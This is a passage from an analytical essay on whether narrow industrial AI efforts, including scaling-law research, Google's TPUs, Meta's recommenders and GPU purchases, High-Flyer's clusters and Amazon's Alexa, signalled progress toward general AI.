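N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the amount of computation, and N꜀, D꜀ and C꜀ are constants. Each law applies when the other factors are not limiting the model's performance. The second law is Baidu's formula written differently, with β = −0.095, so doubling the data lowers the loss by about 6 percent. Doubling the parameters lowers it by 5 percent, and doubling the computation by 3 percent.

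These gains are small, but they continued as computation increased by a factor of about a hundred million, with no sign of stopping. A laboratory could therefore train a series of cheap models to estimate the loss of an expensive one before paying for it. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) describes OpenAI's results as very similar to its own earlier ones, but at a much larger scale.

Later studies revised Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to spend computation. With 100 times as much, they would have made the model about 29 times larger and used only 3.5 times as much data. Amodei gave the newer rule in an interview with a16z, saying that model size and data should each grow with the square root of computation, or 10 times each in this example. Kaplan and colleagues also admitted that they had no solid theory of why the laws held, which made it hard to say when to trust the laws.

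The language curve has the same shape as the speech curve, but predicting text is a much broader task than producing accurate transcripts, so the curve means something different. To predict text well, a model has to get right whatever the text is about. In the interview with Patel, Amodei gave the examples of completing "two plus two equals" and of following a story in which one character moves an object while another is out of the room. Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and also tested them on books and Wikipedia articles. The loss on those texts was higher by a roughly constant amount but improved in step with the loss on web pages. This was only a modest sign of breadth, because every test was still text prediction.

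"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" left open how far a lower loss would improve performance on particular tasks, and warned that a smooth curve could hide abrupt changes in ability. Amodei told Patel that researchers could predict the loss, sometimes to several significant figures, but not when a model would learn arithmetic or programming. In early 2020 the scaling laws were therefore good evidence that larger models would predict text better. Evidence that they would also become broadly capable came mostly from the models themselves, above all GPT-3 later that year.

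It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI owed to Baidu. Amodei says that a few other people, including OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, reached similar views at around the same time. Hestness and colleagues point to a 2001 language study that also seems to show a power law. Researchers would probably have found scaling laws for language without the speech work, though perhaps somewhat later. Baidu did contribute a published finding and a researcher, Amodei, who had seen the pattern early. Skilled staff are a resource that can leave a company, and Amodei later put the pattern to use at OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which existed when he joined Baidu.

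### Google's chip for voice search

Hestness and colleagues pointed out that predictable curves let hardware designers estimate how much a faster chip would improve accuracy. Google had already built such a chip for a more pressing reason. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) explains that Google's engineers had discussed special chips for their data centres since 2006 but decided against them, because the few programs that could use them already ran almost free on spare capacity. The engineers changed their minds in 2013, after a projection showed that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centres to run the neural networks for speech recognition.

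Google started an urgent project to run trained networks at a tenth of the cost of GPUs. Its engineers designed, built and installed the first TPU in 15 months, and Google was using it in its data centres by 2015.

Running a neural network is mostly a matter of multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. The first TPU does this with a grid of 256 by 256 units, or 65,536 in all, each holding one weight. Inputs move across the grid from unit to unit, and the sums build up along the way, so the chip rarely has to fetch numbers from memory. Fetching them takes more energy than the arithmetic does. Each unit does one multiplication and one addition per cycle, and the chip runs at 700 million cycles a second, for a total of about 92 trillion operations a second.

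The engineers also saved energy by rounding the numbers to 8 bits, which allow only 256 values. Eight bits are usually precise enough to run a trained network but too coarse for training, which changes the parameters in very small steps, so Google kept buying GPUs for training. On Google's own workloads, the TPU ran networks 15 to 30 times faster on average than the GPUs and ordinary processors of the time.

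Although speech had prompted the project, the engineers wanted a chip that would suit the networks of 2015 and later. They tested it on six networks, including RankBrain from Google's search engine, part of Google Translate, an image recogniser and a network from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Unlike Deep Blue's chips, the TPU could serve search, translation and Go, because their networks all spend most of their running time on the same kind of multiplication.

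### From running networks to training them

The second version of the TPU, in 2017, could also train networks, and Google began to connect the chips into large machines. The largest machine had 256 chips in the second version, 1,024 in the third and 4,096 in the fourth, which *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes. By then, more than 90 percent of Google's training ran on TPUs.

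| Type of network | July 2016, running | April 2019, training and running | October 2022, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple layered networks and recommendation models | 61% | 27% | 24% |
| Recurrent networks, then common in speech and translation | 29% | 21% | 2% |
| Convolutional networks, mainly for images | 5% | 24% | 12% |
| Transformers | none listed | 21% | 57% |

The first and last columns measure different things, but the change is still striking. In October 2022, large language models made up 31 percent of the training and BERT-type models another 26 percent. *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024) names TPUs as part of the technology behind PaLM 2, one of Google's general-purpose language models before Gemini.

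The third version of Google's TPU had too few chips, and connections too inflexible, to train large language models in a reasonable time. Narrow models for adverts, search ranking and YouTube recommendations still made up about a quarter of the training work, and every TPU since the second version has included circuits designed for them. These circuits take up about 5 percent of the fourth version's chip. Google could therefore spread the cost of its hardware over the advert business and the general-purpose models.

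In 2015 far fewer companies designed their own chips for neural networks than used machine learning, so the TPU was a fairly good sign that Google would have the means to train large models. But it was weak evidence of how close general AI was, because the voice-search projection would have justified the chip even at a company with no interest in general AI. A company also didn't need its own chips to train large models. OpenAI trained its GPT models on GPUs, which Nvidia had first developed for video games and which Meta later bought in large numbers for its recommendation systems. In tests on machines of similar size, the fourth-generation TPU was 1.2 to 1.7 times faster than Nvidia's A100, a GPU released the same year. That is a useful saving for a company that trains models all day, but a competitor could make up the difference by buying more GPUs.

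## Recommendation at Meta and trading at High-Flyer

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, bought many GPUs to choose which posts and adverts to show each user. High-Flyer, a Chinese investment fund, bought thousands while it was using neural networks to trade shares. Meta later built the general-purpose Llama models, and in 2023 High-Flyer founded DeepSeek, an AI laboratory that also trains general-purpose models. The recommender and the trading system contributed hardly any ideas to those models, so the two cases are mostly about the computing power the companies acquired, and about whether the companies knew, when they bought the chips, how they would end up using them.

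### How a recommendation model scores a video

A recommendation model estimates how likely a user is to respond to a particular item, for example by clicking on it. The service then shows the items with the highest estimates. *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems* (Naumov, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019) describes Facebook's design, usually called DLRM.

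Some of the model's inputs are quantities, such as the hours since the user's last visit. Others are categories, such as which user this is and which video. The number that identifies a user or video is only a label, so the model can't treat it as a quantity. Instead, the model has an embedding table for each kind of category, with one row of learned numbers for every possible value. To process user 5,000, it looks up row 5,000, which is a vector like those RankBrain used for words. A small network turns the quantities into one more vector of the same length.

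The model then compares the vectors in pairs by multiplying and adding, as the Transformer does with queries and keys. A second network combines these products into a single number, which the formula from Google's click predictor turns into a probability.

In this made-up example, the user's vector is (0.8, 0.1) and the vector for the quantities is (0.5, −0.4). Their product is 0.36. To keep the arithmetic short, the second network is just a weighted sum:

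total = 3 × (user × video) + (user × quantities) + (video × quantities) − 5

| Video | Vector | User × video | Video × quantities | Total | Probability of a click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.74 | 0.37 | −2.05 | 11.4% |
| Gardening | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.45 | 0.05 | −3.24 | 3.8% |
| Football | (−0.2, 0.9) | −0.07 | −0.46 | −5.31 | 0.5% |

The service puts the baking video first. If the user skips it, the training program changes the user's row and the video's row so that the product of the two rows falls a little. After billions of such corrections, people with similar tastes have similar rows, although no one assigned meanings to the numbers.

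Real systems predict several responses at once, such as liking a video and watching it to the end. They also work in stages, because they can't run the full model on everything. Meta's advert system has to pick out and rank thousands of adverts within milliseconds, according to Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026).

### Enormous and still narrow

Almost all the parameters are in the embedding tables. A table with a billion rows of 100 numbers has 100 billion parameters, and a large service needs several. Naumov and colleagues wrote in 2019 that such models could have orders of magnitude more parameters than a Transformer. *Embedding Compression in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that the tables in Baidu's advertising system take up 10 terabytes. At the usual four bytes per number, that is 2.5 trillion parameters, about 14 times as many as GPT-3 had.

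But a single prediction uses only a few rows of the table. The other rows hold other users and videos, so a bigger table mostly lets the service cover more of them. Google's n-gram model similarly had one parameter for each sequence of words. A recommender generalises better than the n-gram model, because what it learns from one baking enthusiast affects its predictions for others. It still can't take a question as input, and its only output is the chance that a user will respond.

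### The order that Meta doubled

In *Mark Zuckerberg*, an April 2024 interview, Patel asked Meta's chief executive how he had known, around 2022, that the company would need so many of Nvidia's new H100 GPUs. Zuckerberg said the reason was Reels, the short videos on Instagram and Facebook.

Meta used to rank mostly posts from people and pages that a user already followed, which gave it thousands of candidates. To compete with TikTok, it began recommending videos from anyone, and the number of candidates rose to hundreds of millions. Meta didn't have enough GPUs to train the models for this and fell behind. Zuckerberg decided that the company should never be in that position again, so he ordered twice as many GPUs as Reels and the feeds needed.

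He did not know how the second half would be used. He expected the use to involve training large models, but thought it would probably relate to content, as Reels did. He said the decision was good only in retrospect, and that it came from having been behind rather than from foresight.

At the time of the interview, Meta expected to have 350,000 GPUs by the end of the year. It had built two clusters of 22,000 or 24,000 GPUs each to train its biggest models, together about an eighth of that total. Much of the rest trained recommendation models or ran finished models for users. Zuckerberg did not link particular chips to Llama, but he was explaining how Meta came to have the hardware.

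### Why Meta decided it needed general intelligence

Meta had run an AI research group for about ten years. Zuckerberg said its founders expected useful inventions along the way to general intelligence, and that those inventions did improve Meta's products. General AI was not itself a product. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Meta set up a second group to build leading general-purpose models and put them into its apps.

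At first he wasn't sure that this required full general intelligence. Meta wanted assistants that would answer questions, speak for businesses or chat with the fans of a popular creator, which seemed like fairly limited jobs. The company gave programming a low priority in Llama 2 because few people would ask about code in WhatsApp. Its engineers then found that training on code also made the models reason more carefully about other subjects, so they used much more code for Llama 3.

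His other reason was that customers who contact a business often don't know exactly what to ask for, so a good assistant has to work out what they want and pursue it over several messages. He said that if a competitor solved reasoning and Meta offered only a basic chatbot, Meta's product would be "lame". He concluded that Meta had to solve general intelligence.

Meta had the chips because of Reels, but its reason to build general AI came later, from assistants and from competition. Recommending Reels never required a model that could program or hold a conversation.

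### How good a sign was the order?

Meta's order in 2022 would have given an outsider almost no evidence about whether the company was building general AI. Half of the order was for Reels, Meta's short-video product, and the other half came from a general habit of buying spare capacity. Meta would presumably have placed the same order if language models had stopped improving after GPT-3, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. Patel recalled that investors at the time were unhappy about the spending and doubted that people would want the metaverse, Meta's project for virtual worlds.

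A leaked memo or a source inside the company would not have settled what this ambiguous purchase meant. Even a full account of Zuckerberg's plans would have been misleading, because he expected the spare chips to go to content and had no other plan for them yet.

He gave this account about two years later, when he was in effect explaining a success. But he admits to falling behind TikTok and guessing wrong about the next use, which makes the account more believable.

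The order was better evidence about which companies could change direction quickly. GPUs bought for video recommendations can train a language model, and in 2023 companies without GPUs had to wait for them. But having the chips did not put Meta in the lead. In a statement released with Meta's third-quarter results in October 2026, Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model" (Meta, 2026). This was about four years after the order and well after Llama 3, whose largest version he had expected to lead on many benchmarks. Meta can afford to keep trying because of its revenue, which comes overwhelmingly from adverts. Revenue for the quarter was $64.6 billion, 26 percent more than a year earlier, while costs rose by 68 percent.

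### High-Flyer's clusters

High-Flyer is a quantitative fund, so software chooses its trades from statistical predictions. The system it used in 2020 was at least as narrow as a recommender. Lu Zhengzhe, then its chief executive, described the system in a June 2020 interview, translated in Pekingnology's *CEO of DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer Quant, spoke in 2020*. Neural networks took in prices, trading volumes, economic figures and other data, and predicted how each share's price would change over a set period. Other programs built a portfolio and placed the orders.

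In *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), the fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng, describes the history of its hardware. It started with one GPU and had 100 by 2015 and 1,000 by 2019. Its first cluster, Fire-Flyer 1, cost about 200 million yuan. In 2021 it spent 1 billion yuan on Fire-Flyer 2, which had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs. By 2023 no more than five companies in China had that many GPUs, and the others Yu mentions were big technology companies.

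The two men explained the hardware differently. Lu said in 2020 that the fund's trading models had become too complex for ordinary computers. The cluster let the fund train larger models and develop strategies faster, though he admitted that the returns might not show immediately. Liang said in 2023 that purely quantitative investing would need "just a few cards". He said he had bought the rest mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do, and that it had been clear since GPT-3 in 2020 that progress would take a lot of computation.

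Both had reasons to say what they did. Lu was talking to potential investors in the fund, and was unlikely to tell them that their fees paid for machines bought out of curiosity. Liang spoke a month after High-Flyer announced that it would build general AI, while he was recruiting researchers. The accounts also cover different machines, since Lu spoke before the fund built the second cluster, which was about ten times larger. Trading may well explain most of the first cluster and curiosity much of the second. In public, at least, Liang was still talking about investment in August 2019, when he gave his first roadshow speech, on the future of quantitative funds, according to Geopolitechs.

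The design of Fire-Flyer 2 is better evidence than either interview. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a DeepSeek paper co-written by Liang, explains that most popular neural networks in 2021 had fewer than 1 billion parameters and fitted easily into a GPU's memory. The engineers therefore chose a cheaper version of the A100 without the fast links between GPUs found in Nvidia's own servers. Each server did basic arithmetic about 83 percent as fast as Nvidia's for 60 percent of the price, and the whole cluster cost roughly half as much. Large language models have to be spread over many GPUs that constantly exchange data, so a company that had firmly decided to build one would probably have paid for the links.

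But the engineers left room in the servers to add links between pairs of GPUs, and they added them when language models took off. An and colleagues write that this went "as expected". They wrote this with hindsight, in 2024, but the space was part of the original design. High-Flyer seems to have built a machine for deep learning in general and kept open the possibility of language models. This is more deliberate than Meta's doubled order, but it falls short of a plan to build general AI.

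In April 2023 the fund announced that it would work on artificial general intelligence. Xu (2023) reports in *Chinese Quant Hedge Fund High-Flyer Won't Use AGI to Trade Stocks* that Lu then insisted the fund would not use AGI to trade shares, because AGI was "much more useful and valuable". A month later the new organisation was named DeepSeek. Liang told Yu that its models had no direct connection with finance. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, High-Flyer lent it staff and paid for its research, and DeepSeek had no plans to look for other investors. Its R1 model later beat OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests.

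### Trading firms that only traded

In 2020, High-Flyer's reliance on neural networks would not have distinguished it from many other firms. Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma in the United States had used statistical and machine-learning models for years, and neither had founded a general AI laboratory by 2023. In China, High-Flyer was one of four funds the industry regarded as leaders, and Yu described it as the only quantitative fund in the race to build large models. If there were 50 such firms (a made-up number) and one founded a laboratory, a firm that used machine learning heavily in trading had a 2 percent chance of founding one.

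The number of GPUs doesn't work well as a sign either, though it looks more promising because 10,000 seems far too many for a fund that needed "just a few". XTX Markets, a trading firm in London, built a research cluster of more than 20,000 GPUs and uses it to forecast prices. Liang's remark about a few cards is also hard to take literally, since one of the most successful trading firms evidently finds thousands worth paying for.

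High-Flyer stood out because its founder openly wanted to train large models of his own. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that people who knew him thought the GPUs were an odd hobby. One business partner remembered a "very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who talked about a cluster of 10,000 chips but couldn't explain what it was for, beyond saying it would change the game. The partner didn't take him seriously and assumed only giants such as ByteDance and Alibaba could do that.

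Talk of this kind is usually weak evidence, as it was with Larry Page. Liang's deserved more weight because he was spending 1 billion yuan on something his investors hadn't asked for. Heavy spending with no good business explanation is more informative than talk alone or heavy spending that has such an explanation, like Meta's order. Still, the evidence would have been hard to use, because an observer would have needed to know both what Liang was saying in private and how much computing power a trading firm needs.

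### Recommenders that work like language models

Since 2024, recommendation has borrowed heavily from language models. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) addressed a weakness in Meta's older models, which stopped improving when engineers gave them more computation. It introduced a replacement called HSTU, which treats a person's history as a kind of text, made up of items and responses, such as "baking video, watched to the end; football video, skipped; gardening video". The model then predicts the next response. To find candidates to recommend, it predicts the next item instead.

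This is next-word prediction with actions in place of words, and the network uses a modified form of attention. The main difficulty is the vocabulary, because a language model chooses from around 100,000 tokens, whereas a large service has billions of items and gains new ones every minute. But the new design needs far less preparation by hand. Engineers had given the older models thousands of calculated features, such as how often someone had clicked on a topic, and HSTU can mostly infer these from the sequence.

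The older models' performance levelled off at about 200 billion parameters, while the new ones kept improving up to 1.5 trillion. The largest used nearly as much computation in a year of continuous training as GPT-3 did in total. In tests on live users, the version that ranks items raised the main measure of engagement by 12.4 percent and the main measure of consumption by 4.4 percent, compared with a system that hundreds of people had tuned over several years.

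Zhai and colleagues say that quality follows a power law, as in the scaling laws for language. The formula they fitted to one measure is in fact logarithmic:

hit rate = 0.15 + 0.0195 × ln C

C is the computation used for training per day. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the model's first 100 suggestions included an item the user responded to. Multiplying C by ten raises the hit rate by 0.0195 × 2.30, or about 4.5 percentage points. The two kinds of curve look much alike over the range tested.

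Others have questioned how much of the gain is due to HSTU itself. *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (2025) found that a standard Transformer did about as well as HSTU on different data, with two-thirds as many parameters. The Chinese delivery company Meituan put some of the hand-made features back because the pure sequence lost information, according to *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025). It looks as if treating behaviour as a sequence and making the model bigger mattered more than the details of Meta's design.

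The improvements have continued, but their size depends on the measure. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports 30-day tests of a successor to HSTU on a video service with billions of daily users. Consumption, which includes the time people spend watching, rose by 4.11 percent, and various kinds of engagement rose by 2 to 8 percent. Broader measures rose much less, with visits up 0.217 percent and daily users up 0.037 percent.

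### GEM, Meta's large advert model

In 2025 Meta applied the same approach to adverts with its Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM). Meta (2025) describes it as inspired by large language models and trained on a similar scale. In the second quarter of that year, GEM raised conversions (purchases or other actions an advertiser wants) by 5 percent on Instagram and 3 percent in the Facebook feed.

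GEM is too large to score every advert for every user quickly enough, so Meta uses it mainly to train hundreds of smaller models. These learn both to imitate GEM's predictions and to match what users did. GEM can also apply what it learns in one place to another, for example by using responses to video adverts on Instagram to improve predictions for the Facebook feed.

Meta has also been merging its smaller models into what it called "simpler, more general models", and it told investors in October 2025 about the resulting gains (Meta, 2025). The number of models that rank and recommend adverts had fallen by about 100 since 2023, according to PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*. In a project count like Google's, this would have appeared as a decline in machine learning. The merged models are more general only in that they cover more apps and more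 types of advertising campaign, and all of them still predict responses to adverts.

By August 2026 GEM had trillions of parameters in its embedding tables and billions in the rest of the network. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) reports that the computation used to train it had grown fourfold in a year, and that training ran on several thousand GPUs. Software written for language models "does not directly transfer" because it works best on long inputs of equal length, whereas one user's history may have hundreds of events and another's tens of thousands. Padding the shorter histories could waste half the computation. Meta's engineers rewrote much of the software and doubled its efficiency, but GEM still uses only 20 to 25 percent of the chips' theoretical capacity.

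An advert ranker in 2026 could have trillions of parameters, include a form of attention, follow a scaling law and use thousands of GPUs. In 2020, that combination would have suggested a language model.

### Could predicting behaviour lead to general AI?

One argument is that systems like GEM are less narrow than they look. Language models became general by predicting text, which can be about anything. Recommenders predict what people will do next, which also depends on almost everything, including their tastes, plans and the news. They have more data too. Zhai and colleagues estimate that a large service handles a few orders of magnitude more tokens per day than GPT-3 processed in all its training. On this view, a big enough model of behaviour might pick up broad knowledge as GPT-3 did.

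But a log of clicks leaves most of this out. A written argument contains its own steps, so a model that predicts it well has to follow them to some extent. A log records that user 5,000 watched video 81 to the end, but not why. In one of Zhai and colleagues' tests, a recommender that had only descriptions of the items put the right one among its first 100 suggestions 11.6 percent of the time, while a version that had only the record of interactions did so 35.6 percent of the time. Most of the accuracy came from knowing who had responded to what, which suggests that a recommender needs to know little about the content.

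This reply depends on the training data, which may change. Meta plans to train GEM on text, images, audio and video from across its apps and to have it "reason". If Meta does this, it will be harder to distinguish a recommender from a general-purpose model.

### Language models inside recommendation

A company can also start with a model that already has broad knowledge and teach it to recommend. Zhai and colleagues noted in 2024 that, when data was plentiful, language models had yet to beat ordinary methods on a standard test of film recommendations. The usual approach was to write out a person's history in words, which makes the input very long when the history has thousands of entries.

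*PLUM* (2025) describes a more compact method that YouTube uses. Each video gets a short code based on its content, so similar videos have similar codes. Engineers add these codes to the vocabulary of a pretrained language model, then continue its training on viewing histories and text about the videos, which connects the codes with ordinary language. A last round of training teaches the model to generate the code of a video that the user is likely to watch next.

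PLUM now runs on YouTube alongside older systems and is the first neural model there to work without large embedding tables. Starting from a language model gave better results than training the same network from scratch. Knowing about language therefore helps predict what people will watch, which somewhat weakens the point that a recommender needs to know little about content. However, the model already had this broad knowledge before it processed any viewing histories.

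The researchers next want the model to mix video codes with ordinary sentences, so that it could recommend a video and discuss it in the same reply. Such a recommender would be fairly general, and its generality would come from the language model it started as.

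## Amazon's Alexa

Amazon launched its voice assistant, Alexa, in 2014 with the Echo, a speaker that people talk to. Unlike an advert ranker, Alexa was a language product from the start. By 2019 it was in more than 100 million homes, and the division behind it grew to about 10,000 employees. But Alexa did not grow into a general-purpose model, and in 2025 Amazon rebuilt it around large language models, some of them from Anthropic.

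### How Alexa handled a request

The original Alexa was a collection of small machine-learning models and thousands of hand-written rules, according to *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI* (Goldman, 2024), a Fortune article drawing on interviews with more than a dozen former employees. Amazon supplied the basic functions, such as timers and music, and outside developers added others as "skills", which are much like phone apps.

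*Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) describes how Amazon's engineers designed the system for skills, with a horoscope skill as one example. Suppose its developer names it Star Reader (an invented name), and a user says, "Alexa, ask Star Reader what the horoscope for Gemini will be on Friday."

1. A small program in the speaker listens for the wake word, "Alexa". When it detects the word, the speaker starts recording and sends the sound to Amazon's servers.
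2. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text. It combines a general n-gram model, similar to the one in the first Google Translate, with a grammar for Star Reader alone, which makes "Gemini" a likelier guess than "Jiminy".
3. A classifier chooses the intent, meaning the action the user wants. Star Reader might offer two, GetHoroscope and GetLuckyNumber, and the classifier picks the first.
4. Another model fills the slots, which are the details the action needs. Here Sign is "Gemini" and Date is the coming Friday.
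5. Alexa hands the intent and slots to the developer's program, which looks up the right text and sends it back for Alexa to read aloud.

*SkillVet* (2021), a study of Alexa skills in 11 markets, points out that a skill never runs on the user's speaker. For a horoscope skill, no part of the system has to represent what a horoscope is, beyond a list of star signs and a few typical sentences.

### Why more skills did not make Alexa general

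To add a skill, a developer listed its intents and slots, wrote sample sentences such as "what will the horoscope for {Sign} be on {Date}", and programmed the answers. Amazon's software then built one recogniser that accepted any request that fit a sample exactly, and trained another to predict what differently worded requests meant. Training took minutes, and developers needed no knowledge of machine learning. Alexa had more than 25,000 skills by November 2017 and more than 130,000 by the end of 2021.

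These skills let Alexa do much more, but people had to build each one. The skills also could not work together. Once a user had opened Star Reader, even Alexa's own functions were unavailable until the skill ended. Finding the day with the best horoscope and booking a restaurant for that evening would take two skills, and 25,000 skills make about 312 million possible pairs (25,000 × 24,999 / 2). Under the 2017 design, a developer would have had to build a new skill for each useful combination.

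However many functions a product has, it does only what its developers provided for. A system with general ability can also attempt requests that nobody planned for, so one can tell the two apart by making such a request, but not by counting functions. In 2017, when Alexa's own functions couldn't handle a request, the most it could do was look for an existing skill that seemed to match and suggest it.

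Skills shared some learning. They used the same general speech model and ready-made slot types such as dates, and Amazon said it used transfer learning so that Alexa could learn "from one skill to another or even one language to another". This made new skills more accurate with few examples, but Star Reader could still only give horoscopes.

Kumar and colleagues noted the trend towards training one network from end to end, citing Google's 2016 translation system, but they preferred separate parts that engineers could update independently. They also wanted to stop a bad third-party skill from harming the rest of Alexa. These were good reasons for a product in 2017. Google and Microsoft released similar kits for their own assistants within a year of Amazon's, so an observer could not have used a big catalogue of skills to predict which company would build general AI.

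### Prasad's route to general intelligence

In 2019 Rohit Prasad, Alexa's head scientist, explained why Alexa could not hold a proper conversation: "reasoning and context have to come in" (MIT Technology Review, *Alexa needs a robot body to escape the confines of today's AI*, 2019). But he also thought that Alexa led towards general AI. At the end of 2021, in the Amazon Science essay *"Ambient intelligence" will accelerate advances in general AI*, he called ambient intelligence "a pragmatic path to general AI". Ambient intelligence is AI that is present throughout a person's surroundings, responds to requests and anticipates needs.

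Prasad went further in a June 2022 interview with Amazon Science, *Alexa's head scientist on conversational exploration, ambient AI*, arguing that ambient intelligence was the most practical route to what he called generalizable intelligence. By his definition, a generalizable system can do multiple tasks, adapt quickly to a changing environment, and learn new concepts and actions with little human help, but it need not be able to do everything. He said that Alexa already contained more than 30 machine-learning systems and that customers kept demanding more of it, so it "can't just be a collection of special-purpose AI modules". It would have to learn on its own and apply what it learned in new contexts.

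He was right about the modules, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Customers' demands give a company a reason to want a more general system, but don't show that improving the current one will produce it. Larry Page's reasoning about perfect search had the same gap.

Prasad's examples varied in quality. He credited Alexa with common sense because, when a customer asked for a Super Bowl reminder, it found the date, converted the time to the customer's time zone and gave the reminder ten minutes early. Programmers can write all of these steps by hand, so his use of "common sense" is one of Mitchell's wishful mnemonics. He also said that Alexa could learn that a customer's words for lighting settings applied to speaker settings too, which is at least a small generalisation.

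Prasad's best evidence was the Alexa Teacher Model, a large language model with billions of parameters. Amazon applied what the model learned to language understanding, dialogue, speech recognition and even scene recognition in images. One model that helps with several tasks is close to a milestone researchers had proposed in 2016. However, the Teacher Model was too slow to answer live requests, so engineers used it to train smaller models and then adapted each of those to a particular use, as Prasad explains in his Amazon Science essay. Amazon had in effect turned a fairly general model back into a set of special-purpose ones. The gains were also evidence for language models rather than for ambient intelligence, since a company that sold no smart speakers could have seen the same gains.

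### From ChatGPT to Alexa+

In mid-November 2022 Amazon began laying off staff in the division that makes Alexa, which reportedly lost billions of dollars a year. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. Alexa employees tried it within hours and found that it at times wrote better code for controlling some Alexa features than Amazon's own systems did (Wall Street Journal, quoted in Del Rey, 2024, *Leaked Amazon documents identify critical flaws in the delayed AI reboot*). OpenAI had not built ChatGPT to control Alexa, so this was much better evidence of generality than another thousand Alexa skills would have been.

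In 2023 Amazon put Prasad in charge of a new group whose goal was AGI. That September it demonstrated an Alexa that ran on Amazon's own large language model, but it did not release this version widely. One reason, according to Goldman, was that Alexa had separate teams for the home, music, shopping and so on, and each wanted to train the new model further on its own kind of request. When the music team did this, the model could get worse at controlling lights and thermostats, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. One scientist said that tuning the model for 12 such areas was "almost a lottery". The old design had avoided this problem by keeping functions separate, so that work on one did not damage the others.

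The documents Del Rey obtained date from August to November 2024. Testers gave the new Alexa 4.57 out of 7 for satisfaction, against a target of 5.5, and it took too long to reply. Amazon planned to launch it with just over 300 skills, compared with about 100,000 on the old Alexa. Yet the new assistant could hold conversations that the old one couldn't.

Amazon announced the new version, Alexa+, in February 2025. Its software sends each request to whichever language model offers the best balance of speed and accuracy. Amazon says these models include its own Nova and Anthropic's Claude. Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon had by then invested $8 billion in Anthropic. The model can use several outside services in a row, for example to book a restaurant and then text the details to a friend. Each type of task has its own group of services and instructions, which Amazon (2025) calls an "expert".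 These are still narrow tools, but a general-purpose model now interprets the request and decides which to use. If a company offers no direct connection for software, Alexa+ can use the company's website as a person would.

Everyone in the United States and Canada can now use Alexa+. Amazon has opened early access in at least nine other countries, including Japan in late October 2026, as ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026) reports. Amazon (2026) says "hundreds of millions" of customers use its new Alexa experiences and talk to Alexa two to three times more, but it does not define "experiences". *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping assistant alone had more than 400 million users in a year.

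Prasad left Amazon at the end of 2025 and now runs the robot maker Boston Dynamics. Boston University's profile *Rohit Prasad* credits him with building up Alexa and creating the Nova models, so some of Alexa's senior staff moved into general AI. Amazon's narrow services may also contribute to general AI. GeekWire reported that Prasad told a Seattle audience in 2025 that the company was using them as "reinforcement learning gyms", where new models practise tasks and learn from the results.

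### Competing explanations

Former employees blame Amazon for Alexa's failure to lead, and Amazon disputes much of what they say. Most of them spoke anonymously, and at least one had been laid off. Amazon, which had a product to defend, called their details "dated". One of their claims can be partly checked. Former staff told Goldman in 2024 that privacy concerns kept Alexa's teams from using Claude, and Amazon denied this without giving evidence. The following February, Anthropic announced that the two companies' teams had worked closely throughout the previous year, which supports Amazon's denial, at least for Alexa as a whole.

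Mihail Eric, a scientist at Alexa from 2019 to 2021, puts much of the blame on the architecture in *How Alexa Dropped the Ball on Being the Top Conversational System* (2024). He writes that each skill "acted like its own independent bot", so Alexa could not carry a conversation from one skill to the next. This explains well why Alexa stayed narrow, but not why Amazon fell behind, because Google opened its assistant to developers in much the same way and still built leading general-purpose models in its research laboratories. Apple's Siri, an older assistant with similar technology, had the same difficulties as Alexa.

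Eric also describes a badly divided organisation. Getting internal data took weeks, and his team sometimes had to train Transformers on ordinary processors. It tried to work with a cloud team that was also training large models, but after several weeks of half-kept promises the two teams went back to working separately. These divisions surely slowed Amazon down. But Google also had two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, until 2023, and it had no public chatbot when ChatGPT appeared. Internal rivalry is too common in big companies to explain much by itself.

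The data from Alexa users was of little use for building a general-purpose model, though it had looked like Amazon's greatest advantage. Eric calls the 500 million Alexa devices sold a "mind-boggling user data moat", but another former scientist told Goldman that customers spoke to the devices in "Alexa language", meaning short commands such as "turn on the lights". The team therefore had to generate artificial conversations for training. OpenAI had no devices in people's homes and trained its models mainly on text from the web. Former staff also complained of too few up-to-date chips. Amazon replied that it had access to hundreds of thousands of GPUs and other AI chips.

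Amazon stresses how hard it is to make language models act reliably. A chatbot that pauses for a few seconds or gets a fact wrong can still be useful, but people expect the right light to come on at once. Amazon also had to preserve the features that hundreds of millions of people already used. These difficulties explain much of the delay between 2023 and 2025, but they can't explain the years before ChatGPT, since OpenAI's models were also slow, costly and prone to mistakes, and OpenAI still released them in a product that only had to talk.

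The remaining possible explanation is that Amazon had no strong reason to build anything general. Eric writes that every scientific project had to serve a product, usually within a quarter, and that his research team constantly had to justify its existence. A senior data scientist told Goldman that he had warned his managers about generative AI in mid-2022 but failed to persuade them. The old Alexa was good enough at timers and music, and a general-purpose model would have been a very expensive way to do the same jobs. I think this best explains why Amazon didn't build a general-purpose model first. The same explanation applies to Meta, which set up its group for general-purpose models only after ChatGPT, but not to OpenAI, whose founders set out to build AGI.

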